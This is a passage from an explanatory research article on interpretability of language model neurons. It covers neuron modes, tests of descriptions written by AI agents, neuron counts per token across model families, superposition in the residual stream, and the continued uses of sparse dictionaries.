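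Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped the cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways:

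- **Detection:** A judge used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** A judge predicted the neuron's value on each token, and the team put those predictions into the model in place of the real values. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching it off.
- **Writing new text:** A model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

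The detection test is fairly easy because it uses random text for comparison. A description as loose as "American states" could separate most passages about Colorado from random ones, but separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. Simulation is more demanding because the predictions have to work inside the model, but the 73% is a share of only the damage that a simulation could undo. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.006.

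Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers misjudged neurons by looking only at what activates them. They used the output-token directions to study what neurons add to the stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

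### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each needed on a token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

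| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

As Gemma 3 models got larger, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model, with 62 layers, needed about 4,600 neurons per layer. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries are designed to have 10 to 150 active latents at a time, but they lose more of the model's ability. Even if every neuron is interpretable, a complete account of one prediction would be far too long for a person to read.

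The 7.8% figure also excludes a shared expert that processes every token, which Goodfire left untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, but needs 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with k-means made neurons look almost as selective. The researchers haven't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on token identity.

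These results limit the claim about sparsity but don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one role. A large model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons on a token, and each could still have a clear role. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% estimate.

The choice of texts could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. Dictionaries have failed on unusual input before. For example, error nodes obscured how Claude recognized a disguised request for malware. Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the model, but their descriptions may still be wrong on such text.

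### Superposition in the residual stream

A model with readable neurons could still use superposition elsewhere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that whether a model uses superposition is a separate question from whether its neurons are polysemantic.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. If a model has 60 layers, and each layer has four neurons per stream dimension, then 240 neurons write to the stream for every dimension. Their output directions can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron serves only one function. As further evidence,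 she cites a method that splits a model's weights into components, which produced fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

This overlap makes connections between neurons hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron for French writes a direction that has a dot product of 0.2 with the direction a later neuron for chemistry reads. The two then appear connected in the weights even if they are never active together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such accidental connections in a one-layer transformer. They point out that even a perfect set of features would have this problem, because the features would still share the same narrow stream.

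### Which dictionaries would still be useful

If Cammarata and Tigges are right, dictionaries trained on MLP neurons, like Anthropic's first one in 2023, would lose their main purpose. Transcoders would also be less necessary, since researchers could trace a computation through the neurons themselves without error nodes for the MLPs. Judging by the counts from inneratom-ai, transcoders would still be useful as summaries, because a graph with a few hundred latents is easier to study than one with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

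Under Linsefors's argument, dictionaries would still be useful for the residual stream, because its coordinates have no special meaning and researchers need some way to choose directions. The output-token method could replace a dictionary for finding the directions of concepts that can be named in one token. Those directions account for at most 10% of the variance, so the rest would need other methods.

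NLAs compete with dictionaries most directly in audits, where an investigator wants to know what a few puzzling activations contain. They are too slow to monitor every token, and they don't show how one part of a computation leads to the next. They also have no fixed units to count. OpenAI found its "toxic persona" latent by comparing the activity of the same latents before and after training, which would be much harder with free-form descriptions. Finding patterns in large collections of text also depends on measuring the same latent across many examples, and the arguments about neurons don't affect that use.
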